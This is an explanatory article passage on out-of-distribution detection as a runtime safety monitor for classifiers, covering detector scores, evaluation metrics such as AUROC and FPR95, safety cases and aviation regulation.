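# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety mechanism for deployed classifiers

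## Distribution shift, detectors and the numbers used to grade them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a deployed machine-learning system receives inputs that differ from its training data. It is mostly applied to classifiers, programs that sort photographs, scans or text into a fixed list of categories. A classifier with excellent test results can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, often with no sign of the failure in its output. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags these inputs so that a person or a backup system can take over before a wrong answer does harm.

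Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already set out the simple method and the grading scheme that later work built on. Much of the interest in the field comes from driving and medicine, where a confident mistake can injure someone. The standard grades, defined below, measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but not how much harm it prevents once installed.

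### What a classifier computes

Take a neural network that developers have trained to tell cats from dogs. For each photograph it computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale; a larger one simply counts more strongly in favour of its class. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

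share of dog = e^(dog logit) / (e^(cat logit) + e^(dog logit))

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 1 for cat and 3 for dog. Raising e to each logit gives about 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 22.80. Dividing each by that sum gives 12% for cat and 88% for dog. The classifier outputs "dog", and many systems report the 88% as its confidence.

The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", because the shares always add up to one and the largest always wins. This relies on what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed set assumption, that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. A photograph of a fox might produce logits of −1 for cat and 1 for dog. Both are lower than before, which could have served as a warning, but softmax depends only on the gap between them. The gap is still 2, so the answer is again "dog"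 at 88%. That figure only compares dog with cat, so it is not the probability that the picture contains a dog.

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can give a confident answer when shown an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class a probability of 91% on average. They attributed this partly to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common family of network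 designs, confidence is almost always high far from the training data.

### A dark dog, a fox and an aeroplane

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. In benchmarks, ID inputs are the test set, which contains images from the same collection that the developers kept back from training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, which can happen in more than one way.

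If the training photographs were all taken in daylight, a very dark photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. The picture looks different, but its correct label is still one the classifier has, and the classifier may well choose it. Formally, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. The fox and the aeroplane are examples of semantic shift, or novelty. The classifier has no label for either, so any label it assigns is wrong.

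Researchers disagree about whether a dark image of a dog should trigger an alarm. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, count a blurry dog as in-distribution on the ground that a classifier should still recognise it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that a system deployed at night also needs a detector for covariate shift, because its performance is likely to drop even though the categories are familiar. Yang and colleagues say the answer depends on the application. Most image classifiers should cope with a change of lighting or style, but the developers of a medical classifier may prefer it to refuse anything that departs from the training data. This choice affects grading, since an alarm on the dark image counts as a success if the detector is meant to catch covariate shift and as a false alarm if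 it is not.

The boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is unclear in other cases too. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog breed missing from the training set as OOD, which would surprise many users of a dog classifier. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can draw an absolute line in advance, because that would require a perfect detector.

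Within semantic shift, near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, as the fox does, and far-OOD inputs, such as the aeroplane, do not. The working assumption is that near inputs are harder to detect, but benchmark designers separate near from far in different ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD images also have an obviously different style. Zhang and colleagues sort by content when the classifier's training data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object: photographs of other objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, they found sorting by content too ambiguous and instead grouped the OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder by definition.

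Detection can be easier when an unfamiliar object resembles what the classifier looks for. Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on a skin-lesion classifier using images that contained ink marks, which were absent from its training data. One well-known detector's AUROC (explained below) was 31.5% higher on red ink, which resembles the lesions, than on black ink, which does not. Most of the 40 methods they tried performed worse when the foreign object looked unlike the part of the image the classifier relies on.

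Several related tasks have similar names. Anomaly detection looks for items that deviate from a single notion of "normal", without sorting normal items into classes, and it may flag a very odd cat photograph from the training distribution. Adversarial-example detection looks for inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong answer. Robustness is a property of the classifier. A robust classifier labels a shifted input correctly, whereas a detector can only flag it. Strength in one of these is poor evidence of strength in another. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy, calibration, robustness to shift, robustness to attack and OOD detection on more than 500 models, and found the five largely independent.

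### The detector at run time

A photograph arrives. The classifier computes its logits and settles on an answer. Meanwhile the detector computes a single number for the photograph, the score s(x), from the logits, from the network's internal activations or from the image itself. Here a higher score means a more unusual input; some methods run the other way. The detector then applies a fixed cut-off, the threshold λ:

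reject the input if s(x) ≥ λ; otherwise accept it

If the detector accepts an input, the system acts on the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it ignores the answer and uses a fallback, which might be to stop, hand over to a person, use another sensor or refuse to answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that warns its driver and hands back control when it encounters a scene unlike any in its training data.

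An OOD detector is one kind of runtime monitor, a component that accepts or rejects a model's predictions during operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, describes their job as catching errors early and adapting the system's behaviour, so the mechanism includes the response as well as the alarm. Some authors, including Corso and colleagues, say the detector should flag inputs outside the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, rather than inputs that differ from its training data.

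Developers have to set the threshold before deployment, when they have plenty of ID examples but cannot know which OOD inputs will turn up. So they commonly set it from the ID scores alone, at a level that accepts most ID inputs. Wherever they set it, the detector can accept an OOD input (a miss) or reject an ID input (a false alarm).

False alarms matter because the fallbacks they trigger have drawbacks. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a control system in which an OOD alarm triggers a recovery plan that the designers prepared in advance. The monitor occasionally triggered the plan when the system would have stayed within its safety limits without it, and the design had no way to return to normal operation afterwards.

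### Grading a detector by hand

Ten invented scores are enough to show how the usual metrics work. Five are for ordinary daylight photographs of cats and dogs, three are for photographs of foxes, and two are for photographs of aeroplanes.

| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (ID) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Foxes (near-OOD) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Aeroplanes (far-OOD) | 0.80, 0.90 |

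The detector scores one of the cats, at 0.70, as more unusual than any of the foxes. No threshold can therefore separate the two groups without error, and choosing a threshold means trading misses against false alarms.

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate describe this trade-off. The first is the share of positive cases that a test labels positive, and the second is the share of negative cases that it labels positive. Whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive is a matter of convention. If ID inputs are positive, the true-positive rate is the share of ID inputs the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector missed, not a false alarm, which confuses many readers.

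| Threshold λ | ID accepted (true-positive rate) | OOD accepted (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in a single number.

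Counting pairs is an easier way to get that number, because the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. Five OOD and five ID photographs make 25 pairs. The fox at 0.30 scores higher than three of the ID photographs, the foxes at 0.50 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and both aeroplanes score higher than all five. So 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100 and would report this as 84.

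The AUROC depends on what is in the test set. The detector ranks 11 of 15 pairs correctly on the foxes alone, an AUROC of 0.73, and all ten pairs correctly on the aeroplanes alone. The same detector would have scored higher on a test set with a higher proportion of aeroplanes.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well even when its scores look useless. For example, the digit classifier that gave random noise 91% confidence usually gave genuine digits even more, so Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 0.90 when they used that confidence as the detection score. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss individual inputs badly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing and measured an AUROC of 0.97, yet the network gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty.

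AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. The other common metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID photographs, the acceptance rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so reaching 95% means accepting all five. This requires a threshold just above 0.70, such as the 0.75 in the table. At that threshold the detector also accepts three of the five OOD inputs, all three of them foxes, so FPR95 is 60%.

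The strange cat at 0.70 accounts for most of that. Without it, the threshold could drop to 0.45, only one fox would pass, FPR95 would fall to 20%, and AUROC would rise from 0.84 to 0.95. No single photograph matters so much in a test set of thousands, but FPR95 still depends on the most unusual few per cent of the ID inputs.

Papers also define FPR95 differently. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID inputs as the positive class, as above, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still does. Others make OOD the positive class, so that FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that some researchers cite one another's results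 while switching between the two definitions without saying so. The choice of positive class affects FPR95 but not AUROC. In the example, the detector needs a threshold of 0.30 to catch all five OOD photographs, and at that threshold it rejects two of the five cats and dogs. Its FPR95 is therefore 40% under the second definition, compared with 60% under the first.

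## What a safety case needs from a detector

An engineer who has to show that a car or an aircraft is safe needs to know more than a detector's AUROC or FPR95, including whether the alarm comes early enough and whether the system responds to it safely. Machine-learning researchers began recommending detection for safety before they could answer those questions, and safety engineers have since tried to fit it into their own methods.

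### Two papers from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out research problems related to accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. One problem was how a system behaves in conditions that differ from those it learned from. In the paper's examples, a cleaning robot might use harsh factory chemicals in an office, and a system managing a power grid might overload it after confidently but wrongly detecting a shortage in one region. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect.

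The goal is a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data, with some sign when it does not, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. OOD detection is an attempt to provide that sign.

Amodei and colleagues were less sure about what should follow an alarm. In an emergency, people may not have time to answer a question, and for complicated outputs it may be unclear what to ask. Control engineers already had methods for keeping a machine within reach of a safe state, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined these methods with detecting OOD failures. The control system with a prepared recovery plan, described earlier, is one later attempt to do so. They also warned that a safety check can itself fail silently on unfamiliar data if it relies on a trained model, as many OOD detectors do.

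Later the same year, Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that classifiers which give no sign of a likely mistake could cause serious accidents. They studied separately whether a classifier will get a given input wrong and whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one test of the second question, they trained a classifier on film reviews and checked whether it was less confident on reviews of other products. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that earlier work on anomaly detection had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's reuse of existing public datasets therefore made detectors much easier to compare. But their experiments included no fallback and no accidents. Their paper and the earlier one both gave safety as a reason for the research, but neither tested whether detection makes systems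 safer.

### Why developers want a detector

Detectors are needed because a deployed system will eventually meet something its developers did not prepare it for, however careful they are. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that some situations are too rare, too expensive or too dangerous to record in advance as training data. The world also changes after deployment, as when a town alters its road layout.

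The system needs protection while it is running, because checking the classifier more thoroughly before release helps only up to a point. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that methods for proving properties of a neural network worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers. Testing could handle larger networks but offered no proof. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists further obstacles. A network that learns from examples has no full specification, its answers are hard to trace, and images vary in too many ways for anyone to check every condition it might meet. Because networks also tend to be confident when wrong, the paper concludes that measures taken before deployment are often not enough.

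In some machines that protection can be a simple rule. The same survey describes a factory robot that must not collide with a person. The robot can compare its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, without identifying the obstacle. Emergency braking in a car is harder. The car should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and it cannot tell the two apart from a simple laser reading. Stopping for everything would make the car far less useful. A camera image contains the missing information, but extracting it takes a neural network, which engineers then need some way to check.

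The ideal check on a classifier compares its answer with an independent source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, which makes such a comparison difficult. An OOD detector avoids this difficulty because it only has to assess whether the picture resembles the training data, without independently identifying what is in it.

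### Hazards, safety cases and operating conditions

A safety case is the documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers start by identifying hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian in its path. They then derive safety requirements for the whole system and work out what each component must do to meet them. The case needs approval before deployment, and someone has to keep it up to date while the system is in service.

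Every safety case assumes certain operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather, a geographical boundary and time of day (such as flying only between 10 am and 2 pm) as possible limits. Software can check a clock or an altimeter directly, but it is much harder to specify which camera images belong to the domain.

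The ODD and the training distribution do not have the same boundary. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader built for the European market to show the difference:

- A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it.
- Another European sign may be in the training data, yet the network has failed to learn it.

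Dario and colleagues match these cases to different monitors, which they later test on runway detection. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, an OOD monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for inputs on which the model will fail. One kind of monitor cannot simply replace another. If the European car were driven on a Chinese motorway that looked much like a European one, an OOD detector might raise no alarm, but a location check would show that the car was outside the conditions its safety case covers.

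### Completing the argument

If the developers of the sign reader want to rely on an OOD detector in their safety case, they have to establish everything in the first column below.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence the developers need | What the detector can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is reliable inside its domain | Representative data and independent tests | Help in finding gaps in the data |
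| The system notices departures in time | Miss rates and delays for departures that could cause harm | The alarm itself |
| The fallback is safe | Tests of the fallback from the situations in which alarms occur | A trigger for the fallback |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An analysis of everything that can still go wrong, and how often | Its own miss and false-alarm rates |

A detector supports the claim about reliability only indirectly. During development, it can reveal road signs or weather conditions that the training set barely covers, and the developers can then collect more data or narrow the ODD. Once the system is on the road, the detector accepts inputs that look familiar, but the classifier may still misclassify them.

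The detector's main job is to detect departures, and it must do so quickly as well as accurately. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in two seconds, so an alarm that takes two seconds may be early enough for a warning sign 200 metres before a bend but too late for a stop sign 30 metres away. AUROC doesn't measure delay, so the developers have to measure it separately.

Even an accurate and timely alarm is of little use without a safe fallback. Handing control to the driver works only if the driver is ready to take it. Similarly, EASA (2026) says in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, including training, alerts and the means to override the system.

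The remaining risk, or residual hazard, includes departures the detector missed, errors on familiar inputs, and fallbacks that went wrong. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who skip the analysis of this risk and treat a detector's accuracy or recall (the share of target cases it catches) as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still fail in the 1% of cases where failure is dangerous. A system can also handle some OOD inputs safely. They add that most OOD research covers the effect of unfamiliar data on the machine-learning component but not how that effect spreads through the rest of the system.

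The same authors nevertheless want numerical requirements for detectors. They argue that a specification should give a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, because developers cannot test against a phrase like "a robust OOD detector". The two positions are compatible if the numbers come from the hazard analysis. The developers would work out how many missed departures the whole system can tolerate, then set the detector's target accordingly. The 95% in FPR95 is instead a convention for comparing detectors. A particular vehicle might need a much stricter figure, or a looser one might be enough.

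### Single alarms, drift and retraining

So far the detector's only task has been to reject individual inputs before the system acts on them. Hodge and colleagues describe several other tasks, which run on different timescales and call for different responses.

A safety case needs the detector to notice gradual drift. If the lights fail in a warehouse, a robot's camera images change at once and the detector can respond to the next frame. The plants around an agricultural robot change over weeks, and no single image may look strange, so the monitor has to compare groups of inputs. If a threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and the robot takes 10,000 images a day, about 500 false alarms a day are normal. If the number of alarms rises to 900 a day and stays there, the images have probably changed, even though no individual alarm proves it. Other monitors apply statistical tests to the inputs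 themselves. A detector that does well on single images may be poor at noticing drift, because a slow change can degrade the classifier before it moves many scores past the threshold.

Alarms can also prompt retraining. Engineers review the rejected inputs, find out what triggered the alarms and add useful examples to the training data. Over time this can widen the range of conditions the system handles, but the added examples will include only inputs the detector caught. The inputs it missed may be the ones the classifier most needs to learn from, and finding them requires another method, such as checking a random sample of accepted inputs. Retraining also means revisiting the safety case, because the earlier tests were of a different model. Hodge and colleagues say that the detector and the description of the ODD may need updating too.

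Lastly, a detector can help engineers check the assumptions of the safety case. A system may encounter thicker fog than its developers assumed, a hospital robot designed to work with staff may now spend most of its time around patients, or an owner may import a car designed for American roads to Britain. In each case, the system is no longer operating in the conditions the safety case covers. Slowing down for one foggy image does not solve that problem. Someone has to decide whether the system should stay in service while the engineers revise the case.

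This kind of checking requires records. In Issue 2 of its machine learning concept paper (March 2024), EASA asks developers to record monitoring results, which could show, for example, drift from the original ODD assumptions. EASA treats this continuing assessment separately from the recordings that investigators use after an accident.

### Rules and standards in 2026

EASA's concept paper guides companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation, but it is not yet binding regulation. Its second issue covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The paper's general aim is that introducing AI should create no more risk than an equivalent traditional system.

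For inputs outside the intended conditions, EASA expects applicants to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects such inputs;
- functions that let the machine-learning component go on behaving as intended when its own ODD no longer applies;
- functions that keep the wider system safe when it leaves its operational domain altogether.

EASA's guidance notes that checking boundaries can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images or language. It says techniques such as an OOD discriminator "could be envisaged" in those harder cases, but does not prescribe them. Separate objectives call for monitoring whether inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, whether outputs stay within performance limits, and whether confidence in those outputs is high enough.

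None of these monitoring provisions sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. Applicants choose their own performance metrics. If the safety assessment is quantitative, the metrics should conservatively estimate how often the machine-learning component will fail in each relevant way. A high AUROC would not be enough by itself, because it does not estimate how often failures occur in operation.

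Citing limited experience, EASA also says in the second issue that it will initially accept no machine-learning components containing items at the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems. These levels apply where failure would be most serious. The limit applies whether or not the component has a detector.

European rules are still developing. The EU AI Act, a general law that sorts AI systems by risk, came into force in August 2024. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 3 June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of consultation. This issue extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that aviation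 authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment. The applicant has to supply and justify the method.

Other industries have their own standards and guidance. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function is inadequate for a situation even though nothing has broken, such as when fog obscures a working camera's view. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on medical devices that use AI.

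## What detector scores measure and what they miss

Every OOD alarm depends on the score s(x), but Li and colleagues argue that none of the usual scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Each measures something related, such as whether the classifier is unsure of the label. A detector that uses this uncertainty, for example, will miss OOD inputs that the classifier labels confidently and flag in-distribution inputs whose labels are ambiguous. They see this as a flaw in the whole approach that better formulas cannot remove.

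Different families of scores fail in different ways and have different possible remedies. As before, a higher score means a more unusual input, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper. It uses the largest softmax share, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and assumes that a classifier will be less confident on unfamiliar inputs:

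s(x) = 1 − largest softmax share

Another option is to skip softmax and use the largest logit with its sign reversed. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses all the logits f₁ to f_K:

E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

The part after the minus sign is the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is large when any logit is large, so energy is low for an input that strongly matches at least one class. Take two invented images and a classifier with three classes:

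| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | 2, −1, −2 |
| Sum of exponentials | 58.32 | 7.89 |
| MSP | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.07 | 2.07 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −2.07 |

The second image's logits are each two lower than the first's. The gaps between the logits are unchanged, so the two images have the same MSP and no MSP threshold can separate them. Their energies differ by two, and a threshold of −3 would accept the first image and reject the second. Energy would also have separated the earlier dog and fox, both classified as "dog" at 88%, because their energies are −3.13 and −1.13.

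Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a little algebra:

log(MSP) = largest logit + E(x)

Familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy than unfamiliar ones. The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the sum of these two values, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images cancels out. In one example, a network trained on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but on pictures of textures, AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

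Energy has its own weakness, because ordinary training does not directly set the overall level of the logits. The training loss depends only on the class probabilities, and as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the log-sum-exp but not those probabilities. Familiar images usually end up with higher logits, but this is a by-product of training, and a different training method can weaken it.

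In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared one architecture and one training set, ImageNet, but were trained by different methods. No detector was best in every case. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then fell slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Some of those methods, such as blending training images together, narrowed the range of the largest logits and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Developers therefore cannot assume that making a classifier more accurate also improves its detector.

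Even scores that retain the overall level of the logits depend on how well an image matches the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that an image can match poorly for reasons other than being out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so no single label clearly fits, even though the photographs are in-distribution. They compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet's larger parent collection that show none of the 1,000 classes. The logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

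The opposite error, missing an OOD input, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. On larger networks trained on ImageNet, the scores did little better than chance at detecting pictures of striped patterns. Over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was above 60% for MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy (which is higher when the class probabilities are more even). Detection was worse for a language model that classifies the logical relation between two sentences. Its FPR95 on sentence pairs from image captions was at least 95%, no better than random scores would achieve.

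### Distances between features

Just before computing the logits, a network turns each image into a long list of numbers called features, written z. Distance-based detectors measure how far z lies from the features of the training images. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training image, for some fixed k. The Mahalanobis score is a squared distance to the closest class average, adjusted for how much the training features vary:

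s(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Using its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly differ. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. A photograph two units from the average dog on the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. If it is two units away on the second feature instead, it scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

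*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) describes two refinements of the Mahalanobis score. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data, so that deviations unrelated to class count for less. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance.

All of these scores measure how unusual an image's features are. They can detect an unfamiliar object only if the network gives it unusual features, which training does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. To recognise cats, the network needed only features that distinguish them from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those features. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance achieved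 an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

To measure the error such overlap causes on a larger scale, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet networks and trained an "oracle" for each OOD dataset. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector never has. On the harder datasets, even the oracle made mistakes on new images. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. Strictly, it is the limit for a linear classifier, and a more flexible oracle might do somewhat better.

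Real detectors fell well short of the oracle, largely because of irrelevant features. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training data in only a few directions, but Mahalanobis distance adds up the deviations in every direction. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants. A developer would have to know which OOD inputs to expect in order to choose the right directions.

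In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in image, text and document classifiers. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples achieved AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors fitted to ID data alone nearly always did worse. The gap in AUROC was only 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers. It was between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near-OOD settings, and 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

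Balachandran also gives a partial explanation, proving that when OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by a shift in their average, the AUROC of a simple Mahalanobis detector depends on the size of the shift relative to the normal variation, but not on its direction. The direction that matters can be learned from labelled examples but not from ID data.

These results support the critique but also limit it, because detectors without any OOD examples did almost perfectly on some far-OOD inputs. The gap may not grow steadily as OOD inputs get closer to the training data. Balachandran reported that it did, but retracted the claim after finding that the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation almost vanished.

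The choice of network matters as much as the choice of formula. Janiak and colleagues compared detectors on 12 pretrained image classifiers, averaging over five OOD datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 40%, against 53% for MSP. But the FPR95 of the maximum-logit score ranged from 30% on one network to 66% on another. A published result for a detector is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a different classifier.

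### Combining scores and combining networks

Since logits and features can fail on different inputs, some detectors use both. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) measures the part of z that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It scales this into an extra logit v, as if there were one more class for odd-looking features, and uses that class's softmax share as the score:

s(x) = e^v / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K + e^v)

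For the image with logits 4, 1 and 0, increasing the extra logit from 1 to 5 raises the score from 0.04 to 0.72. Unusual features raise the score, and a strong match with a known class lowers it.

In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, ViM had an average FPR95 of 38%, slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance. Li and colleagues tested it alongside a simpler hybrid that adds a Mahalanobis score to an MSP score. Both hybrids improved detection of textures for some networks, but neither was consistently better than its component scores on plants or ImageNet-OOD. The network computes its logits from its features, so an object whose features look normal evades both the feature and logit parts of the detector.

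A detector may add more when it is combined with a component built for a different task. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a safety classifier for chatbot conversations with two OOD detectors, which raised the share of unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour caught from 39% to 45%.

Ensembles combine several networks instead of several scores. Each network trains separately on the same data, and the detector checks whether they agree. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over one network's weights. Both split the uncertainty of the averaged answer, measured by its entropy, into two parts:

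entropy of the average answer = average entropy of each answer + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give a photograph 50% cat and 50% dog. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, all of which comes from the individual predictions, and the disagreement is zero. If one network instead gives 90% cat and the other 90% dog, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but 0.37 of that entropy now comes from disagreement. A detector that uses only disagreement can therefore accept a familiar photograph that shows both animals, which avoids one of the failures of MSP.

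Li and colleagues object that disagreement between plausible networks measures how tightly the training data constrains the classifier's weights. More ID data makes these networks more alike, but it doesn't make OOD inputs less common. They demonstrated this by applying a Bayesian method to the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

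That experiment may overstate the problem for ensembles of whole networks. When only a linear last layer is uncertain, a moderate amount of data is enough to determine the model's output on every input. Whole networks can classify every cat and dog in a large training set the same way and still give different outputs for a fox. But they may not, since networks with the same design and training data may also make the same mistakes.

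### Why a better model of the data can be a worse detector

Generative models seem better suited to the task, because they learn what the training data looks like instead of how to label it. Many of them estimate a density p(x), which is high where training examples are common. The obvious score is:

s(x) = −log p(x)

Using a generative model's density to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.05 on photographs of house numbers, meaning it gave a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image about 95% of the time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites later work that attributes such failures to simple background statistics and other low-level features, which unfamiliar images can share with the training data.

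Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why better generative models would not solve this problem. ID values come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector models the ID data as a bell curve with the same width and scores each value by its distance from the model's centre.

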